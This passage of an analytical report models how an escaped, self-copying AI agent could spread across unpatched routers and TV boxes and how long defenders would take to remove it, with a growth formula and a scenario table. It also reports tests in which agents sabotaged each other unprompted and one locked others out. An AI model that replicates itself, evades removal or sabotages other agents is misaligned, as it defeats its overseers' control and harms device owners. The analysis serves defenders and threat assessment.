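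Some household devices may never be patched. LapDogs mainly breaks into routers through known flaws that their owners haven't patched. Unit 42 notes that some TV boxes leave the factory with insecure settings. In November 2026, Google and its partners dismantled another botnet of more than 1.3 million TV boxes, sold with malicious software already installed. Nobody can expect the makers of such boxes to send out security updates.

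A managed server is more likely than a neglected household device to have someone who patches it and notices intruders. An agent could therefore last longest on neglected devices, but it would also find it hardest to retrain itself there.

### AI models that find flaws

Newer models are helping defenders find flaws. In one of Anthropic's experiments, 45 agents running on Mythos Preview searched 15 open-source projects together and found 266 flaws that a separate AI judge accepted as new and valid. Agents running on Opus 4.8, another Anthropic model, found 41. The Council on Foreign Relations says Mythos Preview can find more than ten thousand flaws in supposedly secure systems, but it doesn't explain how the flaws were counted.

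Neither number measures how many flaws were fixed. A defender has to write the repair, test it, release it and get owners to install it, while an attacker can use a flaw straight away. A public repair can even help attackers by revealing a flaw that remains on machines whose owners haven't installed it yet.

The same experiment also gives some idea of how many flaws remain after a thorough search. Anthropic had other Mythos Preview agents search the core parts of the projects independently, using about a quarter as much text. They found 21 flaws, of which the cooperating agents had found only 12. About half of the cooperating agents' 266 flaws were in the core parts too, or roughly 133. Biologists estimate the size of an animal population in a similar way, by catching animals twice and counting how many turn up both times:

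total ≈ (133 × 21) / 12 ≈ 230

The two searches together found about 142 of these, which would leave nearly 90 undiscovered (own arithmetic). The estimate is rough because it rests on only 12 flaws that both searches found. It is probably also too low, since both searches would tend to find the easy flaws and miss the hard ones. The cooperating agents were still finding flaws at a steady rate when the test ended.

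Fixing every flaw that one search finds may therefore still leave many for an attacker to find. A weaker model may be unable to find the remaining flaws, though, and the comparison between Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 suggests that the choice of model matters a lot. If each new model finds mostly flaws that older ones can't, a frozen agent would slowly run out of openings in software that defenders keep checking and patching.

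Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models lag frontier models in cyber capabilities by about half a year, so defenders using frontier models would have that much of a lead even over an agent that switched to each new open-weight model. Palisade's replication test showed that frontier models are improving quickly enough for such a lead to matter. But it does little to protect a machine whose owner takes a year to install a patch.

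### Opponents that respond

Defenders, unlike patches, can respond to what an agent does next. Anthropic tested how agents behave when others are working against them. It told three agents running on the same model to convert the same program, each to a different programming language. At first, none of them knew about the others. Anthropic ran the test 120 times for each model, for up to four hours each time.

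With every model, the agents soon assumed that the others were getting in their way on purpose and began sabotaging them. They changed tactics as their opponents responded, without a person telling them how. The Mythos 5 runs ended in a truce 98% of the time, though in some of them one agent had first locked the others out. Most runs with Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 ended by force or never reached a settlement.

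These agents were adapting to live opponents, which the agents in the replication experiments didn't have to do. But they were equals with conflicting jobs, and a truce made sense once they understood this. A defender would have no reason to agree to a truce with an intruder, and the owner of a machine can turn it off. All three agents also ran on the same model, so the test can't show how an older model does against a newer one. A more useful test would give an older model control of some machines and have newer models try to remove it over several weeks.

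Defenders could also lie to an agent, for instance by planting false notes for its copies to read. In another of Anthropic's tests, an agent had to use reports from four sources to choose between options, such as two routes. One source sometimes lied, and nobody warned the agent about this. As the lies became more frequent, Mythos 5 still chose correctly about 85% of the time, while the Sonnet models fell to 62%. An agent with frozen weights would probably stay about as easy to deceive as when it escaped, unless it learned to keep notes on which sources had misled it.

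Copies that tell each other the truth may still make poor decisions as a group. Anthropic gave groups of four agents a decision in which the facts they all knew pointed to the wrong answer, while facts that only one agent knew pointed to the right one. Mythos 5 groups chose correctly about 85% of the time, compared with 17% to 36% for groups running on other models. A single agent with all the facts was nearly always right. Copies of an escaped agent might similarly ignore the one copy that had worked out how defenders were finding them.

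### Growth and removal

A simple calculation shows how much adaptation would matter. Suppose that each copy of a frozen agent makes 0.2 new copies a day, and that defenders remove 5% of all copies a day. As owners install patches, the copying rate halves every 90 days, while the removal rate stays the same. On day t, each copy therefore makes this many new copies:

0.2 × 2^(−t/90)

The rate falls to 0.1 on day 90 and to 0.05 on day 180. Defenders are then removing copies as fast as the agent makes them, and after that the population shrinks. Adding up the gains and losses gives its size on day t, compared with its size at the start:

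N(t) / N(0) = exp[(0.2 × 90 / ln 2) × (1 − 2^(−t/90)) − 0.05t]

On day 180 the part in square brackets is about 19.5 − 9 = 10.5, so the population has grown about 35,000-fold, if there are enough machines to infect. The population doesn't shrink back to its original size until about day 510. Even an agent that never adapts could therefore cause trouble for well over a year.

If the agent finds new openings quickly enough to offset half of the decay, the copying rate takes 180 days to halve instead of 90, and the peak moves to day 360. If it offsets all of the decay, there is no peak, and the population keeps doubling every 4.6 days as long as it can find machines. The table also shows what happens if defenders speed up instead (own arithmetic).

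| Case | Time for the copying rate to halve | Copies removed per day | Peak | Growth by the peak |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frozen agent | 90 days | 5% | Day 180 | 35,000-fold |
| Frozen agent, patching twice as fast | 45 days | 5% | Day 90 | 190-fold |
| Frozen agent, removal twice as fast | 90 days | 10% | Day 90 | 54-fold |
| Adaptation offsets half the decay | 180 days | 5% | Day 360 | 1.3 billion-fold |
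| Adaptation offsets all the decay | Never halves | 5% | None | No limit |

Doubling the speed of either patching or removal brings the peak forward to day 90, but faster removal leaves a much smaller population. In this example, defenders gain more from getting better at finding copies, although patching also protects machines against other attackers.

The starting numbers are only illustrations, but they aren't far from the little evidence available. Removing 5% of the copies each day halves their number in 14 days, and Palisade cited a median of 10 days for a company to notice an intruder. Zhou and Freeman expect a replicator on household devices to have "a doubling time of days". The 90 days are harder to justify, because most owners patched against Conficker faster than that, while the remaining infections took much longer to disappear.

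That slow group could change the result. If owners patched two-thirds of the machines quickly and then stopped, the copying rate would fall to about 0.067 a day, still above the 0.05 a day at which defenders remove copies. An agent that never adapted would then keep spreading, and its copies would double about every six weeks until it ran short of machines.

In practice the supply of devices to infect would run short, so billion-fold growth is impossible. Starting from one copy, the agent that offset half the decay would reach two million devices, about as many as Kimwolf infected, by around day 140. After that, its copies would increasingly find machines that it or rival botnets had already infected. Chance also matters while there are few copies. At these rates, a single first copy has about a one in four chance of leaving no lasting line of descendants.

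The calculation also assumes that defenders remove a steady share of the copies. A large population attracts more attention, as Kimwolf did with its record-breaking attacks, so removal might speed up as the agent spreads. Defenders might also disable thousands of copies in a day by blocking something those copies all depend on, such as a rented model. The agent would probably progress unevenly too, finding one new method that gets it into many machines and then nothing for months.

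Even offsetting all the decay wouldn't require capability growth, since a steady supply of new tricks would be enough.
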